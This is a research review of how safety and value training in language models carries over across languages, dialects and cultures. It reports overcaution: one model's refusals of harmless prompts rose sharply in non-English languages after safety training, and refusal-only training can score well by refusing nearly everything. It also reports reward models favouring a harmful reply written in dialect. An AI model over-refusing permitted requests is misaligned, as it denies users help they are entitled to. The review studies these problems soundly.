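The best predictor of agreement was how consistently a model answered the same question when asked again. This is partly because random variation lowers any correlation. If a model's repeated answers correlate with each other at only 0.36, they cannot be expected to correlate with any country's at more than 0.6, the square root of 0.36. Noise may therefore account for some of the apparent distance from local values, but the distance is large. The highest correlations between models and populations were around 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study correlated with each other at between 0.7 and 0.95.

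### Chatbots' replies vary less than people's preferences

Because few users ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied replies to 60 everyday requests, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each request, participants chose among a balanced reply, two replies expressing opposite values and the ordinary reply of a Llama model. For instance, someone who mentions a bereavement might prefer religious or secular comfort.

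Most of the requests concerned the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and the main analysis used only these. In every country, people's preferences centred on the balanced replies but spread widely in all directions. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely in English, and used GPT-4o to identify which values the replies expressed. Nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner of the map. Only 41% of people's preferences fell in the area the models covered. The models leaned less towards secular, self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

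Some of the spread among people is probably due to chance. Each person saw 20 requests, only about seven of which concerned any one dimension, so even participants who chose at random would have had scattered scores. The models' scores were less affected by chance because they were averages over all the requests. Chance would not explain why the models cluster in one corner while people centre on the middle, so the evidence that the models lean is stronger than the evidence on how much people vary.

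This uniformity limits what models can learn from preference data. Raters usually choose among at most four sampled replies. In Zhang and colleagues' test, averaged across models, only 15% of four-reply sets contained at least one traditional reply, and 30% contained at least one survival-oriented reply. A rater who wants a traditional reply usually can't choose one, so that preference rarely appears in the data, whoever the raters are.

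To test the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM, an international collection of rated conversations, and had GPT-4o choose replies according to a given value, such as tradition. They then trained Llama models on these choices by several methods, including DPO. When the candidate replies came from ordinary sampling, the trained models expressed the value more strongly than the original models did in about half of comparisons, no better than chance. Using PRISM's own replies, which came from 21 models, hardly helped. But when a single model was told to write the four candidates together and represent diverse values, the trained models expressed the value more strongly in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

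GPT-4o both chose the training replies and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have preferred the trained models. But the judge was the same in every version, so the difference must come from the candidate replies. Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM.

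### How far the scores can be trusted

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the strongest criticism of survey comparisons in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five leading models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the presentation, either by reversing the order of the answers, so that a scale ran from "not at all important" to "very important", or by asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the same data. A researcher who used only one format could therefore mistake its effect for a cultural difference.

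A chatbot's answers also depend on the options it is given. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked the model to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another. It favoured some of the 11 countries when the scale had no neutral point, but chose "no preference" for every pair when they added that option.

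They also questioned whether agreement on some topics predicts agreement on others. They had models answer as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance. The same was true of the human survey data, so a few dimensions may be a poor basis for judging any culture, whether the answers come from models or people. Santurkar and colleagues found more direct evidence that agreement varies by topic, as even OpenAI's generally liberal models came closest to conservatives on religion. *Clash of Languages* (2026) likewise found that the effect of a prompt's language on a model's political lean shrank or reversed depending on the topic.

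Jo's training experiment seems to point the other way, because training a model on survey answers about one topic brought its answers closer to the public's on nearly every other topic. But making the untrained model's answers less concentrated, by the same amount for every question, produced more than half of full training's improvement on new questions. Much of the gain could therefore have come from spreading the answers out, which would help on any topic without teaching the model anything about opinions.

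Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from particular countries. On average, the models' answers were about six times as far from the human answers as countries' answers were from each other. An automatically improved prompt with examples reduced this to about twice as far. Some of this gap probably comes from the comparison itself, because the dataset records only national totals, and a single choice tends to be further from a national average than another national average is.

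Nguyen and Ahmad tried to measure the instability instead of only demonstrating it. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across 30 wordings) / spread between models

A ratio above 1 means that a single answer can't reliably distinguish the model from the others. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but another by only 0.1.

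The general lean towards self-expression persisted in these checks. Individual answers can be noisy even when their average over many wordings is fairly stable. The ratio also compares models with each other, not with countries. Santurkar and colleagues reported that their results held when they changed the prompt and the order of the answers. Zhang and colleagues found a similar lean in free replies, where answer order does not matter. It is therefore reasonable to believe that most models lean towards Western or self-expressive values in English, but not that a particular model is closer to Denmark than to Sweden.

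Better designs average over many wordings and answer orders, include a neutral answer and report refusals. One Llama model that Nguyen and Ahmad tested refused every version of the questions on homosexuality and abortion. Leaving such a model off the map hides what may be an effect of its behaviour corrections. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their plans in advance, so that they can't pick the format with the most striking result. *Clash of Languages* addressed a similar problem after the fact by checking 330 defensible ways of analysing whether languages group by civilisation, and the median result was close to chance. Other researchers replace direct questions with situations that call for a decision, as in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026).

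### Matching opinions and behaving well

Even a perfectly reliable score would be little help in predicting whether a correction carries over. A chatbot whose answers on national pride are closest to those of Swedes might never insult a user in Lagos, and one that matches Nigerian opinion on every question might still address an elder too familiarly or know of no local helpline. Opinions matter most where advice depends on them, for example when an adult asks whether to obey a parent about a job. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether results from multiple-choice questions hold in conversation. Zhang and colleagues' free replies suggest that the general lean does, but people in that study chose the reply they preferred and were not asked whether any reply was harmful. Checking for harm requires tests of how chatbots behave.

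A developer may also have good reasons not to match a chatbot's answers to a population's opinions. Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset "a probe rather than a benchmark" because a close match could reproduce racist views or create echo chambers. Durmus and colleagues make no claim about the ideal level of representation, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether closer agreement is better.

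Suppose 70% of a country's people say homosexuality is never justifiable. A chatbot that matched their answers exactly would say the same in seven conversations out of ten, including those with gay teenagers asking for help. A developer could reject this behaviour and still want the chatbot to know how most families there would react, because safe advice might depend on it.

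## Training experiments that correct in one language and test in others

A direct way to measure carry-over is to correct a model with data in one language and test it in others. The strongest evidence so far that data in one language can be enough comes from *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same text. They then tested the models in 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Indonesian, using openings likely to provoke toxic continuations.

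Each model wrote 25 short continuations of every opening, and Google's Perspective program scored them for toxicity. In mGPT, a small multilingual model, the average chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the chance fell from 49–64% to 15–23%. Li and colleagues think the larger models improved less because their training method changed under 2% of their parameters.

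One Spanish prompt contained a threat to kill gay people. Before training, mGPT continued it with an insult, and afterwards with a news report in which the president confirmed the young people's deaths. The new continuation contains no abuse, but it hardly rejects the threat, so the scores may reflect wording more than meaning. Training also made the text somewhat less fluent by an automatic measure.

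### Why English training reached other languages

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in mGPT's 196,608 neurons, units that respond to certain inputs and make certain words more likely. Using English data, they found 36 that became active on toxic openings and promoted toxic words. Some of these promoted words with related meanings in several languages, such as the English, Spanish and Russian words for sex. The neurons were also active on toxic openings in many of the other languages, and after DPO their activity fell in all 17. Dampening the 36 neurons, without any training, cut average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

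If the correction works through shared meaning, it should work best in languages that the model represents much as it represents English. To test this, Li and colleagues took 200 toxic openings in each language and checked how often the English text with the most similar representation was the correct translation. Toxicity fell more after English training in languages where the match was correct more often. The correlation was 0.73, so this measure accounts for about half of the variation between languages in how much toxicity fell.

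Spanish, Dutch, Swedish and other Western European languages did best, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech did worst. Those four also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of similarity to English from the effect of the amount of pretraining text.

The result fits the theoretical case for narrow data, which depends on shared representations and shared judgements. But Li and colleagues tested no low-resource languages, because Perspective does not support them, and they did not analyse toxicity specific to one culture. They also cited several studies that found little carry-over for a different correction, teaching models to refuse malicious requests.

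### Refusing harmful requests in 12 languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, examined refusals under more controlled conditions. They had language models write harmful requests in 12 European languages, and paired each request with a refusal as the preferred response and a harmful answer as the rejected one. They then used DPO to train two Llama models, which others had altered to no longer refuse, on different mixes of languages.

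The test contained 1,400 new requests per language, and automatic classifiers judged the replies. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies to 59% of requests, and the 70-billion-parameter model to 68%. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies after training.

| Language tested | 70B, English only | 70B, six high-resource languages | 70B, all except English | 70B, all 12 | 8B, English only | 8B, all 12 |
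|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| German | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Italian | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| French | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Spanish | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Portuguese | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Polish | 2.1 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Czech | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
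| Slovak | 13.5 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| Slovenian | 19.8 | 11.1 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Lithuanian | 8.2 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Latvian | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| Average | 5.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

In the larger model, English training removed most harmful replies in every language, but it left 20% in Slovenian and 14% in Slovak. Training in all 12 languages brought every rate down to 1.5% or less. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English data alone are not enough and describe the 12-language mix as best for both models.

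Their figures support this only for the larger model. In the smaller one, English-only training left fewer harmful replies on average (2.5%) than training on the 12-language mix (3.5%) or the six high-resource languages (3.2%). The mix without English left the fewest, at 2.1%.

The smaller model did well after training on English data, but it answered in the user's language nearly 40% less often when users wrote in German, Czech, Slovak or Slovenian. The test counts an English refusal as safe even if the user can't read it, so some of the apparent carry-over may come from the model switching to English, in which it had learned to refuse. The larger model nearly always answered in the user's language, so its results are easier to interpret.

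The mixes also differed in size, with 2,889 examples in the English-only set and 34,668 in the 12-language set, so the larger model's improvement could come from more languages, more examples or both. A fairer comparison would spread 2,889 examples over the 12 languages, about 240 in each. Harmful replies in Slovak and Slovenian fell by roughly half when the training data went from English to six high-resource languages, even though neither Slovak nor Slovenian was added. This hints that low-resource coverage doesn't explain all of the improvement.

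Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on one language at a time, using 2,889 examples each time. Training in English led to the lowest average rate of harmful replies across the 12 languages (2.5%), followed by French (3.5%). Latvian led to the highest, about 21%. In seven of the 11 other languages, training in English left fewer harmful replies than training in the tested language, although the switch to English may have helped here too.

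Carry-over was also much stronger in one direction than the other. After English training, the model gave harmful replies to 6% of Latvian requests, but after Latvian training it gave them to 35% of English requests. The distance between two languages is the same in both directions, so distance alone can't explain the difference. The model probably learns more from examples in a language it already knows well. If so, a small set of examples in a low-resource language may be a poor substitute for English examples, even for correcting the model's replies to speakers of that language.

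Related languages did help each other. Slovak training left under 5% harmful replies in Czech, for example, but 17% in the more distant Slovenian.

### Sixteen languages left out of training

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) created training data in 44 languages and a separate test in 60. They replaced the harmful phrases in English prompts with labelled gaps, such as one for an illegal substance. A language model then translated these templates and filled the gaps with harmful, harmless or local terms.

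They fine-tuned several models on these data, mixed with ordinary instructions, and then applied DPO. The table compares the percentage of harmful replies to translated prompts in the 43 non-English training languages with that in the 16 languages absent from training.

| Model | Training languages, before | Training languages, after | Absent languages, before | Absent languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
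| Apertus 8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

The languages absent from the training data ended at most 1.2 points above the others. Some of them had close relatives in that data. Bosnian, for instance, is very similar to Croatian and Serbian. But Basque and Georgian have no such relatives, and in Apertus their rates still fell from about 14% to under 2%. This is good evidence that a correction can work in languages it never included, but the training used 44 languages, so it does not show what English alone would have achieved.

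In some African languages, the training worked less well than it did on average. In Apertus, harmful replies fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, neither of which was in the training data. They fell to under 1.5% in Yoruba, Amharic and Swahili, which the training data included. But in Olmo, harmful replies in Amharic rose from 6% to 23% even though the training data included Amharic. The original rate may have been low only because the model could write little useful Amharic.

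Neuwinger and colleagues also measured over-refusal, using harmless prompts with the same structure as the harmful ones. Olmo refused about 10% of these in English both before and after training. In the other languages, its average refusal rate rose from 3% to 20%, and its rate in Swahili rose from 0.3% to 45%. Olmo's tendency to refuse carried over better than its ability to tell when a refusal was needed. By contrast, Apertus's average fell from 10% to 6%. The figures for Olmo may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

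Over-refusal is a concern for the refusal experiment in 12 languages, which used only refusals as preferred replies and did not measure how often the model over-refused. Neuwinger and colleagues took a public Llama model trained on that dataset and tested it on another set of harmful prompts. It gave no harmful replies in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, although its training data were entirely European. The correction may have carried over very well, but a model that refused almost everything would get the same score.

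The content of training examples may matter as much as the number of languages they cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on cases similar to the test also improved the test score, but it did not improve the results of separate audits. The study did not compare cultures, so it remains unknown whether such training also carries over better between populations.

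### Low-resource languages inside the model

If the shared-meaning account is right, corrections should carry over less well to languages that a model represents poorly. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They defined a model's English safety signal as the difference between its average internal representations of harmful and harmless English prompts. They then measured how much of that signal appeared when the prompts were in each African language.

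If going from harmless to harmful prompts shifts a model's representation by 10 units in a certain direction in English, and by 1 unit in that direction in Hausa, then Hausa retains 10% of the signal. Oppong and colleagues reported detailed results for three models, Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, prompts retained less than 10% of the English signal. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. For literal translations, half of the 12 values were slightly negative.

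For each literal translation, native speakers also wrote a version adapted to local life and ways of speaking. The two versions shifted the representations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means identical. This suggests that language, rather than local content, was the main obstacle. The evidence is not conclusive because the researchers subtracted the same harmless prompts from both versions, so any difference in subject between the harmless and harmful prompts would make the two shifts look more alike.

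A weak signal also doesn't mean that a model will give a harmful reply. Oppong and colleagues did not measure replies, but Neuwinger and colleagues did, for a Llama model of similar size. Before they trained it, the model gave harmful replies to 9% of translated prompts in Hausa, 15% in Amharic and 17% in Swahili. Oppong and colleagues found almost no English signal in Hausa and the strongest in Swahili. The prompts differed between the studies, and some Hausa replies may have been harmless only because they were useless. Even so, the results for these three languages give no sign that a stronger signal means safer replies.

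Li and colleagues studied languages with much more pretraining text, which makes their findings easier to reconcile with these. A model may well use the same representation of abuse for English, Spanish and Dutch but not for Twi.

### An instruction with opposite effects

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reported a correction that reduced harm in English but increased it in Japanese, whereas a correction that fails to carry over usually has little effect. The correction was an instruction given during use rather than further training. Fukui had Llama 3.3 70B play groups of ten people talking through a story set in a residential facility where an authority figure becomes increasingly coercive. Fukui instructed some or all of the ten, in English, to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people.

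Fukui scored each conversation with an index that rose with the share of remarks containing private thoughts or sexual words and fell with the share containing protective words. When all ten characters had the instruction instead of none, the average index fell from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but rose from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. Each average came from 15 conversations. The increase in Japanese was only just statistically significant (p = 0.038), and Fukui had not predicted it.

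In a larger study of 16 languages, the index fell in eight and rose or hardly changed in the other eight. The largest increases were in Dutch, Italian and French, so a simple contrast between Western and Asian cultures does not fit the results. The split came almost entirely from one part of the index, the private thoughts that characters wrote in brackets or between asterisks. The two groups of languages did not differ reliably in how the instruction affected sexual or protective words.

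It is doubtful that more private thoughts mean more harm. Fukui, a psychiatrist, interprets them as withdrawal, but they could also reflect moral concern. By one measure, the Japanese groups behaved better, since 74% of their instructed characters refused when the story reached forced intimacy, compared with 37% in English.

Fukui then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next. To check that the instruction worked as intended, Fukui required protective words to increase by more than 20%. Neither model met this threshold in either language. In Japanese, protective words fell by 26% in GPT-4o-mini and by 1% in Qwen. In English, the index fell for both models, though not significantly for Qwen. Neither model showed the reversal in Japanese.

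The failed checks make it hard to tell what caused the changes in these two models, or whether the experiments fairly tested if the instruction could backfire. The evidence for the reversal therefore comes from one model and a questionable index. Developers still have reason to test a safety instruction in every language they support, since the same English text produced quite different conversations.

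### What translated prompts can test

A translated prompt keeps its original subject and harm label, so a translated test can show whether a correction works on a familiar threat written in Korean, but not whether it works on threats that only Koreans would make or whether Koreans agree with the label. For example, a request for a joke about the king would seem harmless to most American raters, but publishing the joke could be a crime in Thailand. An English list of harmful requests is unlikely to include it, and translating the list would not add it.

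Suppose 90% of the harmful requests in a country resemble those on an English list and 10% concern local matters. If a chatbot fails on 2% of the familiar requests and 40% of the local ones, a test translated from the English list will give a failure rate of 2%. The true rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%.

Translation can also introduce errors. A model may give a harmless answer to a badly translated threat because the translation obscured its meaning. Writing prompts directly in each language avoids this, but the ideas behind them may still come from elsewhere. In the experiment with 12 European languages, models wrote the requests in each language but followed the same 14 categories of harm, taken from the guidelines for a Meta safety classifier.

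Neuwinger and colleagues tried to add cultural content by filling some of their templates with local groups, institutions and events. With the wording otherwise unchanged, local and generic terms drew harmful replies about equally often. Of the requests that drew a harmful reply with at least one kind of term, fewer than half did so with both and, by their figures, roughly a quarter did so only with local terms. A test with generic terms alone would have missed that quarter.

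Some of these extra failures may not have a cultural cause. Neuwinger and colleagues also found that testing each template with only one set of terms missed about half of the templates that could produce a harmful reply, so almost any change of wording may expose new failures. To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would have to compare local terms with an equal number of additional generic ones.

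A language model also chose the local terms, using a single profile for each language, so Spanish speakers in Madrid and Oaxaca shared one. The few human reviewers found the prompts natural and culturally fitting, but most languages had no reviewer. Every localised prompt kept the harm label of its English original, so these tests would count a refusal as a success even if people in the target population considered the request acceptable or objected to the refusal.

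## Training experiments that change whose judgements are used

A translated training set keeps the judgements of whoever labelled the original. To find out how much those judgements matter, researchers have to train the same model on different people's ratings. Ali and colleagues did this with ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant read five chatbot replies to prompts about gender and rated each on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness (how well a reply recognises and considers the user's feelings). This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies, or 5,475 for each quality. The replies varied widely because they came from a chatbot without safety training, and some followed an instruction to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person.

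Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a reply a higher toxicity rating. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of rating a reply as more emotionally aware, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. Black and White participants did not differ reliably on toxicity, perhaps because the prompts were about gender, not race. Americans and Germans did not differ reliably on any of the five qualities. The experiment compares social groups within two rich Western countries, so it can't show whether a correction built there would work in Nigeria or Vietnam.

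### Feedback from contrasted groups

Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black participants. They used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' replies on a 100-point scale. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's.

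None of these contrasts significantly affected the quality that the models were not trained on. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ reliably in emotional awareness from models trained on men's. The training itself did carry over. Training on the whole pool's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by about 7 points, nearly as much as the 8 points gained from training on emotional awareness directly. The differences between groups may have been too small to detect on the untrained quality. They were small on the trained quality too, since training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points, about seven times the difference between models trained on women's and men's ratings.

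A model with a higher score isn't necessarily better for everyone, because GPT-4o-mini judged all the models by one standard. Ali and colleagues checked its judgements against those of only two human experts, on 50 replies. Black participants didn't judge the finished models, and they might have preferred the ones trained on their own ratings. The experiment shows that a group's judgements affect the model trained on them, but not that the model then serves that group better.

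The results also depend on who took part. With 138 Black participants rating five replies each, the comparison by ethnicity had at most 690 ratings per group. If raters received replies at random, only about a third of the replies in one group's sample would also appear in the other's. All seven models were trained on the same two samples. Their consistent results show that these two sets of ratings had different effects, but another 138 Black participants might have produced a different model.

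Members of each group often disagreed with one another about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both women and men. A value of 0.4 means that disagreement is about 60% as large as chance would produce. A model trained on women's ratings therefore averages over women who often contradict one another, and building a separate chatbot for each group would leave most of that disagreement unresolved. Low agreement also makes small samples unreliable, because the result depends heavily on which members a developer recruits.

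### Five ways of combining the ratings

To test whether the aggregation rule matters, the same team trained the models on toxicity ratings from the whole pool, combined in five ways. The label counts below are estimates based on the number of replies and the finding that raters disagreed on 85% of them.

| Rule | Labels left for training | Reduction in toxicity (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
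| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each reply | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Use one rater per reply | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only replies with full agreement | about 260 | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority votes suppress minority perspectives. The amount of data could explain much of the ranking more simply. Requiring full agreement discards about 85% of the replies, so a weak result is expected. Using one rater per reply cuts the data to a third without changing the kind of label, which alone lowers the effect from 0.242 to 0.146. The majority vote did only slightly better than using one rater.

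Averaging leaves as few labels as the majority vote but performs almost as well as keeping every rating, so the number of labels can't fully explain why the majority vote does worse. Averaging probably does better because it uses all the ratings of a reply. Each reply had about three raters, who chose among five answers. If they chose "strongly disagree", "neutral" and "agree", there was no majority, and the rule picked one of the three at random, which is no better than asking one person.

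The success of averaging also weakens the argument about minority perspectives, because a reply that divides people sharply can get the same average as one that everybody finds middling. The experiment supports using all the ratings a developer has paid for. To show that minority opinions made the difference, researchers would have to keep the amount of data constant and compare results for each group separately.

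In this experiment, other technical choices changed the models at least as much as replacing one group of raters with another. Reducing the five-point scale to a yes-or-no choice lowered the effect from 0.242 to 0.198, although this version also had less data because it dropped the neutral ratings. Training on toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced toxicity by only 0.159.

### African American English

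Dialect is the clearest case of a correction failing a social group because of other people's judgements. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that widely used hate-speech datasets associated features of African American English with toxicity. According to a 2026 review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in the dialect or came from self-identified African Americans. A 2022 study found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A correction built on their ratings would wrongly penalise more of what Black speakers say and miss more of the abuse directed at them.

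In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several methods of reducing toxicity to language models. They then gave the models openings in different dialects and used automatic measures and human judges to assess the quality of the text that followed. The corrections made the models less useful for African American English and for text that mentioned minority groups. They traced this to misleading patterns in the toxicity data, from which the methods had learned to treat harmless features of such text as signs of abuse.

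Those models predate ChatGPT, but some of their problems persist. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity classifier scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. A developer who uses such a classifier to filter data or grade replies would bring that bias into a new model.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used tested rules to convert the prompts and replies into African American English. Accuracy at picking the better reply then fell for all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the question was in mainstream English, but scored a reply that gave a PIN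 higher when it was in African American English.

The reward models also gave lower scores to the converted replies than to the originals. But this may reflect unnatural wording rather than dialect, since speakers had rated some of the conversion rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people. Nine of the 17 models scored the dialect higher, six scored mainstream English higher and two showed no clear difference. These texts had no prompts and came mostly from Twitter, so they are unlike the replies that reward models usually score. The evidence that reward models generally score the dialect lower is therefore weaker than the evidence that they judge it less accurately, although the latter also comes from converted text.

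All 17 reward models preferred replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a similar preference in six larger open chatbots. In that study, adjusting the models' internal representations during use improved the match with the user's dialect about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included prompting and fine-tuning. This method needs no new ratings, but some speakers may not want replies in the dialect.

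These studies document the failure, but none tested the obvious remedy of retraining a model on ratings from speakers of the dialect. Mire and colleagues doubt that more data would be enough. They warn that preference training may hide racial bias learned in pretraining without removing it, and tests of released chatbots have found such covert prejudice.

### Native speakers' ratings of cultural replies

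Several teams have built training data around local questions. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,490 culturally specific questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, and 31,700 replies, most of them from nine language models. Native speakers scored each reply from 1 to 10 for how well it met local expectations, and the researchers used the best and worst replies to each question as a pair for DPO. The table shows scores on 150 new questions per culture, before and after training. GPT-4o gave these scores, which correlated closely with native speakers' scores (0.93).

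| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3 → 7.6 | 4.6 → 5.1 | 3.8 → 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.5 → 6.9 | 5.3 → 5.8 | 5.1 → 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 → 4.9 | 3.3 → 3.9 | 2.6 → 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5 → 3.6 | 2.1 → 2.4 | 2.3 → 2.3 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models that already know more about a culture benefit more from training. Mistral fits this conclusion, but Llama started almost as low as Mistral on Chinese culture and gained more than any other model. The gains clearly depend on the base model, but the starting score predicts their size poorly.

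Versions of the models that other developers had trained further on Japanese text and instructions provide better evidence that knowledge matters. That extra training raised Llama's Japanese score from 2.6 to 5.7, and training on native speakers' preferences then raised it to 6.0. Training on the preferences alone had raised it only to 3.1. This fits the theory's prediction that ratings compensate poorly for missing facts. The cultural tags in *The Culture Funnel* also compensated poorly for them.

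For Chinese, the native ratings raised Llama's score to 4.9, while a similar number of translated general-purpose preferences raised it to 4.2. For Arabic, the two kinds of data had almost the same effect on Llama, although there were about three times as many general-purpose pairs. But the datasets differed in their questions as well as their raters, so Guo and colleagues would have had to ask outsiders to rate the same replies to isolate the effect of native judgement.

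Most of these judgements came from only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers, and a few others rated a sample again. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was high, with an alpha of 0.84 to 0.92, compared with 0.33 to 0.44 in the toxicity study. Many of the questions have answers that people can look up, and the nine models differed greatly in ability, so it was often easy to tell a good reply from a bad one. Two careful people may be enough to catch factual mistakes about a festival, but they can't represent a population's opinion on a contested subject.

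Native speakers do not know everything about their own culture. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers which answers they knew without looking them up. Chinese speakers knew nearly all the answers about social norms and everyday life, but only half of those about specific things such as dishes or places. Japanese speakers knew only 17% of the answers about specific things.

Guo and colleagues came closest to testing a culture absent from the training data. They trained Llama on Chinese or Arabic pairs about the local culture, about foreign cultures only, or an even mixture of the two. Scores on the local culture were lowest after training on foreign pairs alone and highest after the mixture, so foreign pairs helped when added to local ones but did not replace them. Even when training used only foreign pairs, native speakers of the tested language had rated the replies. The other tests of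 generalisation used new kinds of question about the same three cultures.

### Harms that outsiders may not recognise

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian et al., 2024), Cohere researchers tried to combine local knowledge with safety training. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and label each harm as global, meaning people almost anywhere would recognise it, or local. About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local. One local prompt, written in Filipino, asked why the Badjao should not be educated. A reader has to know that the Badjao are an Indigenous group in the Philippines, long excluded from schooling, to see how harmful the question is.

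The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model in six of the languages, mixing safety examples with ordinary ones. After fine-tuning followed by DPO, the model gave these percentages of harmful replies:

| Safety examples used in training | Local prompts | Global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model, calculated from the reported reductions) | 26 | 36 |
| Global harms only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
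| Local harms only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training on global harms alone removed more than half of the harmful replies to local prompts, which means much of the correction carried over between types of harm. Training on local examples worked even better, including on global harms. This might mean that unusual examples teach a broader rule, but the evidence is weak. With fine-tuning alone, the three kinds of training differed by less than 2 points, and it's hard to see why adding global examples to local ones should make a model worse at handling both types of harm.

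After training on both kinds of harm, harmful replies in French became less frequent overall but more frequent in response to local prompts. Aakanksha and colleagues could not explain the increase.

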